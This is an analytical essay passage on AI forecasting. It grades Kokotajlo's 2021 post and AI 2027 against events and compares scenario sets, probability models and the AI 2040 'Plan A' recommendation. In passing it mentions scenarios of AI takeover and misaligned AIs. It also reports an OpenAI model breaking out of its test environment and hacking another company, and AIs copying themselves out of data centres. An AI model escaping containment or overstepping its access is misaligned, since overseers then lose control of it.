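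The experiment would be affordable. Suppose that people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and that researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points between two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² = 392 people

Five groups would therefore need about 2,000 people, probably reading shortened stories. Some should be specialists in AI or policy, because Tetlock's results suggest that knowing a subject does not protect people from the effect. Asking the same questions a month later would show whether the effect lasts, which Phadnis and colleagues left for future research. If people who received both forms gave the same estimates as people who saw only the distribution, showing the numbers beside the story would be enough to correct its effect. If their estimates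 instead matched those of people who read only the story, adding the numbers would have made no difference.

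## How well dated AI scenarios have matched events

Comparing a scenario with events can test it more directly than running experiments on its readers can. Kokotajlo defended dated scenarios partly because anyone can check them later, and enough time has now passed to check two of his.

### The post from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He tried to make the story realistic enough that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible. A story can meet that standard and still be very unlikely to come true. Collier (2026) went through the post with him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and he told her that events had followed it more closely than he had expected.

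| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023: great hype about chatbots, and enough revenue to recover training costs within about a year | Happened |
| 2024: a battle over chips between the United States and China, with export controls | Began in late 2022 |
| 2024: new factories start to relieve the chip shortage | The shortage got worse |
| 2025: AIs play the negotiating game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Happened in 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
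| 2025: companies improve AIs by letting them work longer before answering | Happened |
| 2026: assistants do useful work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Happened, with more users than he predicted |
| 2026: AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet along ideological lines | Did not happen |

In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the chip controls and Diplomacy. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a more systematic assessment, selects 35 predictions for 2022–2024 and rates 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. (The published totals for the last two categories, eight and six, are addition errors.) The share rated completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, and technical predictions did better than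 social ones. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland.

Graders can disagree about loosely worded predictions. In the story, nobody trains anything "substantially bigger" in 2024. The 2025 grader thought this was one of the most impressive hits. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. He also told her that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but that its effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Nobody can score a prediction like that without a way to measure the effect.

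The success of Kokotajlo's post is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because people remember the stories that come true. He wrote it for a workshop on writing such stories. If 20 people each write one, and each story has a 5% chance of being this accurate by luck, the chance that at least one will be this accurate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The published story also stops just before the events that people disagree about most. Kokotajlo later said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He thought many readers who expected such AI to be more than 20 years away had found the published years about right. If so, those years can't show who is right about 2027, because both sides expected similar events until then. Kokotajlo replied that these readers had overlooked how close the story's AIs already were to speeding up AI research.

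Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" shows that he understood the technology better than most people did at the time. He predicted that chatbots would learn to reason by writing notes to themselves and then become agents. He also got the timing roughly right, though he says he was lucky with the exact years. When Collier asked how much this should raise her trust in AI 2027, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 covers fewer years than the 2021 post but more changes in the technology.

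### The pace of events since April 2025

AI 2027 is a fairer test in one respect, because it was famous before most of its dates arrived and so wasn't chosen in hindsight for its accuracy.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, asked how fast events were moving compared with the story. For each numerical prediction they estimated a "pace of progress", which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are going half as fast. In its simplest form the calculation is

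pace = time taken in the story ÷ time taken in reality

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In its scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. The revenue prediction was much closer, at $18 billion compared with OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion.

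Test scores can be treated similarly, by dividing the points gained by the points predicted. In the scenario, AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 of the predicted pace. By the end of the year it had reached 81%, still below the mid-2025 prediction.

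Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the numerical predictions was at roughly 65% of the story's pace. The answer depends a good deal on how one averages:

| Grading | Method | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Means and medians of categories | 58–66% |
| February 2026 | Mean of the 15 individual predictions | 75% |
| February 2026 | Median of the 15 individual predictions | 84% |
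| July 2026 | Preliminary update | About 75% |
| August 2026 | Several sets of measures and ways of averaging | 70–90% |

They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, an overall mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged only 53% of the predicted pace. Their main uncertainty about AI's future is what a given amount of computing power can achieve, so counting computing power seven times would have hidden the slower results that mattered more to them.

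Lifland and Kokotajlo added the July figure as a note to their original post. The figure rose from 65% to 75%, but they could have changed the February figure by at least as much by averaging differently, so the rise alone is weak evidence that AI progress had sped up.

They also used the pace to estimate new dates. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. This method is simple and open, but it assumes that a story that was right about the order of early events will also be right about later ones.

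### Events without numbers

Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 were on schedule. In the story, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a meal, but few people use them, while specialised coding agents begin to change programmers' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both predictions correct. OpenAI launched an agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but the agent struggled to attract users. By September, Anthropic's coding agent was generating revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year.

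Some of the other correct predictions were easy to make. The story's account of how companies train a model to follow a written list of rules was already true when the authors published it, as they acknowledge. They were wrong about the competition between companies. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimate the real gap between the leading American companies at zero to two months. That error matters for the later story, in which a committee at one company decides what happens to the most capable AI in the world.

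The record for 2026 is more mixed. In its August update, the AI Futures Project called the story's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It considered the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss because China's government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects. The story was about right in putting Chinese models some six months behind. In the story, OpenBrain can by then protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but the team doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic deserved the same security rating, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. The largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, though the team thought AI had become more prominent and wondered whether it should have picked a different measure.

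### Behind on some measures, ahead on another

In that August update, AI's speedup of software research was the measure furthest behind schedule. By November, a closely related measure was ahead of schedule.

The change came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually close access to the company. METR's estimate is the source of the 1.7-fold speedup that led the AI 2027 authors to bring their dates forward. The figure is consistent with treating AI's share of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale:

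2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. In the terms of the earlier gradings, events had taken 19 months to reach a point that the story reaches in 24, a pace of about 1.26. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also put it several months ahead. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs.)

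The 1.7 figure is not directly comparable with the story's 50% speedup in early 2026 or its 1.9-fold speedup at the end of that year. The story's figures cover only software research, while the 1.7 figure covers AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from more computing power. If half of all progress came from software research, doubling the speed of that research would raise the overall pace by only 50%.

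Events can be behind a scenario on one measure and ahead on another because the measures cover different periods. Test scores and company valuations reflect everything that has happened since April 2025, while METR estimated how fast Anthropic was moving in October 2026. Progress that started slowly can still be behind the scenario overall even if it is now faster than the scenario predicted. If the speedup is real and lasts, the other measures should start to catch up with the scenario in 2027.

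The measures also concern different companies. The February grading used OpenAI's revenue and value, and METR studied Anthropic. In the story, OpenBrain leads in everything, so a grader who takes the best real company on each measure is comparing OpenBrain with a combination of several companies.

The November estimate is also much less certain than a revenue figure. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3. Even if AI's share were exactly 80%, the speedup due to AI could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR measured the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores but had no decisive evidence of its cause. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders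 can't check the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives some corroboration from Anthropic, which had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI.

If METR is right, the story the authors wrote in early 2025 was closer on this measure than their August model, which gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance even at its most aggressive. That would count in the story's favour, but it would also show how little readers could infer from the August grading about the following season.

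### How much fifteen predictions can show

Fifteen predictions about AI are not fifteen independent tests. When investors put more money into AI, companies buy more chips, train better models and become more valuable, so many predictions succeed or fail together. If every pair of n predictions has a correlation of r, they tell a grader as much about the average pace as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 15 predictions and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 15 ÷ 8, or about two. A long list of correct details can therefore be little more than one correct guess that the AI boom would continue.

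The authors also graded themselves, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the February result. They preferred the averaging method that gave the lower score, and outsiders judged the scenario more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027*, for instance, was published after September 2025 and put events "roughly one month behind" the story. Its author wrote that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, which was too generous about the SWE-bench prediction. Even a one-month delay meant that events moved at only 80% of the predicted pace, because August was four months after the scenario's publication and events took five months to get there.

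Self-grading is a bigger problem when forecasters estimate the outcome as well as make the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo had no direct measurement of AI's effect on software research, so they compared the scenario with their own current estimate. The speedup looked slow in February mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. For time horizons, they had two predictions to choose from. METR's measurements were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached the superhuman coder on the scenario's date, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve the team had published on its website. They reported both, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have reported only the more favorable comparison.

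In August the team dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores. That makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but readers who want to know whether the scenario was accurate need a permanent list that includes the predictions that missed their dates.

Grading the descriptive predictions takes more judgement. In the story, AI models in 2025 no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In reality, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" that year. A footnote excludes incidents that users provoke, and Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't decide how far this one counted, because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that researchers can score revenue and test results but can't yet measure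 whether a model is aligned, which the story's ending depends on.

Graders can reduce this problem by setting the grading rules early. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that also forecast AGI by 2027. It lists three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and its author states what evidence would reverse each verdict. A scenario's authors could specify such evidence on the day they publish.

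### Bets, and warnings that change the outcome

A bet also fixes the rules in advance, has someone other than the author do the grading, and shows how confident each side is. In one of the *AI 2027* team's two confirmed bets, Jan Kulveit staked $800 to win $100 that the 2021 post would prove more accurate than *AI 2027*. That bet is worth making only for someone at least 89% sure of being right, since 800 ÷ 900 is 0.89. The team's own announcement included a joke that Kokotajlo was "basically giving money away" by accepting, so even one of his colleagues apparently expected the new scenario to be the less accurate of the two.

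Diego Basch bet at even stakes that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Lifland's median forecast for that milestone was 2030, so by Lifland's own estimate Basch was more likely to win. Neither bet has been resolved yet.

Basch could also win for a reason unrelated to the technology. If governments slow AI down in 2027 because they fear what the scenario describes, there may be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and the team will owe $100 even though its warning worked. The authors are trying to bring about such a slowdown. In August 2026 they published proposals for pacing American AI development, and the AI Futures Project lists testimony that Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

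Publishing a scenario can change whether it comes true. Readers might act to prevent what it warns about, or officials who read about a race with China might speed up AI development. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the scenario, so nobody can measure its influence on the result.

Since August, the forecasters have responded by forecasting what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This separates a prediction about technology from a prediction about politics, so a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested rather than wrong. But it also gives the forecasters an excuse for missed dates, since some company or government will probably delay something in 2027. They could remove that excuse by stating now how long a pause must last, and how many leading companies must join it, before the forecast no longer applies. Graders could still score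 what the forecast implied for the months before the pause.

### Forecasters who gave only numbers

The scenario's record is more informative when compared with those of people who gave only numbers and probabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts.

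The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

But the people who gave bare numbers mostly started with different beliefs about AI from the people who wrote the scenario. Kokotajlo expected AGI within a few years before he wrote AI 2027. AI advanced quickly in this period, so anyone who expected rapid progress would have scored well in any format. Company leaders did well without writing a month-by-month story, and Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel he joined in August 2025, beat most of its members with plain numbers.

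The scenario was not always closer, either. Like the superforecasters' predictions, it was too low on revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. On time horizons, the numerical forecasts made without a story did better. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. AI passed that in April, and Todd's own forecast of six hours looked on course in October. A typical run of the AI 2027 model at the story's speed gives about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. If the year ends near six hours, most forecasters will have been too low by one doubling and the model run too high by more than four. Time horizons had been slightly ahead of schedule in February, which shows that an accelerating curve can match the early data well and still be far off a year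 later.

Forecasts from 2025 show that accuracy does not depend only on format. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people predicted that year's results as numbers. Their median forecast for SWE-bench at the end of the year was 88%, an overestimate like the story's. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

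The fairest comparison is between forecasts by the same person, and in April 2025 Kokotajlo gave both a scenario and a median date for AGI. In the scenario, AGI arrives in the second half of 2027, 27 to 33 months after publication. His median was mid-2028, 39 months after publication. Reaching AGI by then would require 69–85% of the scenario's pace, and the August grading put the actual pace at 70–90%. By this rough measure, which assumes a constant pace until AGI, his median fitted the first 16 months better than the scenario did. The scenario could still prove more accurate if the speedup that METR reported continues.

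## Whether several scenarios or a probability distribution would serve better

Kokotajlo's median has matched events better than his story so far, but a median date doesn't cover theft, governments or misaligned AIs. Forecasters can also write several contrasting stories, publish a whole probability distribution, or write one story and label it a recommendation. Each of these approaches answers some of the objections to AI 2027 but has drawbacks.

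### Scenario planning at Shell

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, did much to establish scenario planning in the early 1970s. He separated events that were already certain from critical uncertainties, which matter a great deal and can't be settled beforehand. His example of a certain event was a flood down the Ganges a few days after heavy rain in the hills. His team gave Shell's managers several stories about the oil market, including one in which producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped.

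Wack's story of an oil shortage became famous after the embargo of October 1973. Like Kokotajlo's 2021 post, it is remembered because it came true. But Wack wanted his stories to make managers question their picture of the market and think about a shortage before one arrived, and the stories could do that without coming true.

In 1995, Paul Schoemaker, who ran the 1993 experiment in which students widened their ranges, set out a scenario procedure for managers. A planner chooses a question and a time span, lists the trends everyone accepts, and picks the uncertainties that matter most. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four possible futures. The planner drops any that are inconsistent, writes up the others as stories, and checks how a plan would do in each.

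### Five futures from the British government

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that officials built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The original group chose five critical uncertainties and gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out implausible or incoherent combinations. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

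The 2026 version has six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, its adoption, the jobs it displaces, and cooperation between countries. Officials score each from 1 to 5, so there are now 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, and they write scenarios for five of them.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Little adoption, and security measures contain most harms |
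| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Wide adoption, considerable job losses, many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Widespread job losses, with profits going mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Fast growth, misaligned AIs, and a race that pushes safety aside |

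The Government Office for Science assigns no probabilities to its AI scenarios. It calls them "not predictions" and argues that calculating probabilities doesn't resolve deep uncertainty. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario. The scenarios can't be graded as forecasts, because they assume government inaction, which the office is trying to prevent.

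It would be hard to show that the set of scenarios as a whole was wrong, because AI progress must slow, continue or take off, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five. The experts took a greater risk of being wrong in 2023 when they rejected 19 of the 32 combinations, since the world could still end up in one of those. The office also makes ordinary forecasts in its summary of findings, such as that a few companies will go on dominating the most advanced AI and that countries will go on competing over it. Readers can check these forecasts in 2030, although they are much less specific than a prediction of a theft in early 2027.

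The lack of probabilities matters when a policy helps in one future and wastes money in the others. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £6 billion of damage in Take-Off but do nothing elsewhere. It is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a one-in-six chance, or about 17%. An official who buys it is relying on a probability, even if nobody has written it down. Take-Off is one of five scenarios, but that doesn't make its probability one in five, because the experts picked the original five for their variety.

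### Ten endings from a think tank

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses five scenarios, each with two endings, to explore whether AI research automates itself quickly or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The Centre started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster. These questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

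These stories have more plot than the British ones, and they include dates. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In early 2027, a company called FrontierAI bets on a training run five times larger than any public model's. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash and AI becomes an ordinary, useful technology. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and in December 2027 a group of researchers removes that model's safeguards, leading to a wave of automated hacking. That date is no better supported than March 2027 was for the superhuman coder. It does less harm because the Centre calls its scenarios "not predictive", but "within a few months" would serve a policymaker just as well.

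The Centre gives neither ending a probability, and events have already shown what that costs. In Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. But the Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task AI completes about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Plateau looks wrong so far, yet nothing counts against the set, which has faster scenarios to fall back on. Suppose the Centre had given Plateau a 30% chance in April 2025, and that such rapid progress had a 5% chance if Plateau was right and a 50% chance otherwise. A reader could now work out a new probability:

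0.30 × 0.05 ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 4%

Without a starting figure, the reader can only say that Plateau seems less likely than before.

The Centre rejected as unrealistic any arms race between the American and Chinese governments that starts before AI can automate AI research. Ruling out this one pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, so it is a substantial prediction, and a costly government race in the near future could prove it wrong. But the Centre also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Readers who see only the finished scenarios can't tell which futures were left out as implausible and which as less useful, and may expect more trouble than the Centre does.

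A set of scenarios largely avoids the objection that a year in the title reads as a prediction. The 2030 in the British title is when the stories end, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for the year officials expect superhuman AI. The conjunction objection is also much weaker, because no one offers a single story as the forecast. But readers may still find every story convincing, as Tetlock's experts did when their probabilities added up to 158%. If the scenarios have no probabilities attached, readers can't catch this error by checking the total.

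### Dates without a plot

The AI Futures Model is a website where readers can choose or change a forecaster's assumptions and see when milestones such as the automated coder would arrive. According to the AI Futures Project (2026), the original version was based on METR's time horizons. The forecaster decides what time horizon an automated coder would need. The model converts that horizon into "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and calculates when companies will have enough.

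This format largely escapes the conjunction objection, because each date concerns one event and any route to it counts. It also shows the forecaster's uncertainty beside the date, although newspapers in January 2026 still reduced it to a single year. And it is easy to revise. The team left AI 2027 in 2027 to avoid a great deal of rewriting, but it published new forecasts every few months in 2026. (The work of finishing its next story delayed the August update.)

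The model represents how AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but it includes hardly any actors. It leaves out theft by China and committee votes, and it gives the AIs no goals. It estimates when a company could do without its programmers but doesn't cover who might try to stop it.

Separate curves can also hide how milestones depend on each other. Suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2031, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow one year or four years later. If the coder's arrival date and the wait are independent, superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If an early coder always means a short wait, as Lifland's argument about easy and hard worlds suggests it often would, the chance is 50%. The curves for the coder and the wait are the same in both cases. Each run of the simulation keeps this information because it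 is a complete sequence of dates, so a website could show readers a few dozen runs as well as the summary.

One outcome can't refute a probability distribution, but forecasters can score the distribution against it. Someone who spreads the probability over a century has little left for any particular year, so if the coder arrives in 2028, that person will score worse than someone who gave 2028 a 30% chance. Scenario planners face no such penalty for covering every possibility.

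### A story labelled as a recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They send new AI chips to data centres that both countries can inspect, and publish the research done there. In the mid-2030s they pause development when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. If the deal collapses before then, either side can destroy the data centres built under it.

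In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explains that the plot has America make only good choices, while other countries behave believably and try to thwart it when that suits them. *Plan A* recommends the deal and forecasts what would happen if governments made it.

They changed several other things that critics had disliked about *AI 2027*. The story moves year by year instead of month by month. It leaves open who wins the 2028 presidential election and sketches four alternatives to Plan A:

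- Plan D is to race as fast as possible.
- Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China.
- Plan B is to slow down and also hold China back, by anything from export controls to military strikes.
- Plan S is to shut advanced AI development down.

In this story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. Kokotajlo told the legal-affairs outlet Lawfare that the team wanted its scenarios to have different default years because it was unsure of the date. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, had a median estimate of 2030, though Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner. The new story therefore uses its lead author's median, which AI 2027 no longer did by the time it was published.

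The plans also have odds. In the same interview the host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20%, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. Kokotajlo has also put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. Together these figures give

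0.18 × 0.85 ≈ 15%

as the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. That tells a reader far more about the authors' expectations than *AI 2027* did about its two endings.

The alternatives got much less attention than the recommended plan. A co-author told readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement that the sketches had less detail and deliberately ambiguous endings, and the team conceded in a reply that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Readers may prefer a plan with over a dozen supplements to one with a short sketch partly because more has been written about it.

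A single plot also fixes the order of events. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he might regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation would probably come first and make a deal easier. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out another missing branch, in which the American government takes over the AI companies.

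The hardware developer geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, raised the complaint about detail in a different form and thought the story had too little of the right kind. In response to its picture of a data centre in the ocean, geohot asked about the barnacles, the wrong parts that suppliers send, and the three months it takes to make a chip. This is closer to Harms's complaint about smoothness than to the conjunction objection, because the missing details are the small delays that slow real projects down. Exact figures also remained, even for an economy that nobody has seen. Alexander describes a payment to every citizen that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase.

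The 2040 in the later scenario's title drew almost the same objection as the year in AI 2027's. A consultant whom the AI Futures Project had paid to criticise drafts advised it to remove every date after the deal. He feared that many people would remember only that the authors recommend handing power to AIs by 2040. He also found it hard to tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. Alexander, who supports the plan, writes that the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if they need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should give them that long. The risk that treaties break down and hidden projects catch up is a reason to choose roughly a decade, but not 2040 specifically. AI 2027's title also made its authors look more alarmed than they were. The new title could have the opposite effect,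 because someone who saw only the title may conclude that they expect superintelligence in 2040, when they think it will come about ten years earlier unless governments act.

Calling the story a recommendation also makes it harder to check. If Plan A has an 18% chance of happening, there is an 82% chance that nobody can ever test most of its predictions, because the deal they depend on will not exist. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asked for a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. That set would cover some of what one story leaves out, but the team spent most of a year on this one.

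### The theft of Agent-2 in each format

In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in early 2027 by leaking it in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. OpenBrain has its superhuman coder soon afterwards. This detail lets readers see how a theft could work and why it would matter, and they can dispute each step. But they can't tell from the story that its authors were much surer that the theft would happen than that it would happen in that month.

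A scenario planner might instead cross two uncertainties, whether the leading company can stop a foreign government from stealing its model and how far behind China is:

| | China is months behind | China is years behind |
|---|---|---|
| **The company can't stop a theft** | China draws level and both sides speed up | China has a model but too few chips to make full use of it |
| **The company can stop a theft** | Chinese companies catch up by their own research | The American lead lasts, and China considers sabotage or a deal |

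This version shows that a reliable line of communication between the two governments would be useful in all four futures, and that perfect security would not prevent a race if China were only months behind. But it leaves out the servers, so it doesn't show what a security team should look for. It also doesn't indicate which future is most likely.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 35% chance that the superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance that China has stolen the leading company's best model by the time the coder arrives, whenever that is. These invented numbers show that the forecaster is more confident about the theft than about the date. If the coder arrives in 2029, the second forecast can still be scored, while the original passage would be two years off. But the probabilities don't prompt readers to consider how the theft would happen or how the American government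 would respond.

Written as a recommendation, the passage might begin in 2026 with Congress limiting how fast data can leave any server that holds an advanced model. Chinese agents still reach the 25 servers, but at the permitted one megabyte per second, each piece of about 100 gigabytes takes more than a day to get out, and the staff notice. (AI 2040 relies on the same idea to keep AIs from copying themselves out of their data centres.) This version gives the reader a specific measure and a number that an engineer can check, but no indication of whether Congress would pass such a law. And if the author follows Alexander's rule that rivals must behave believably, the agents will next try to bribe an employee to carry the model out on a drive, and the author will need another measure.
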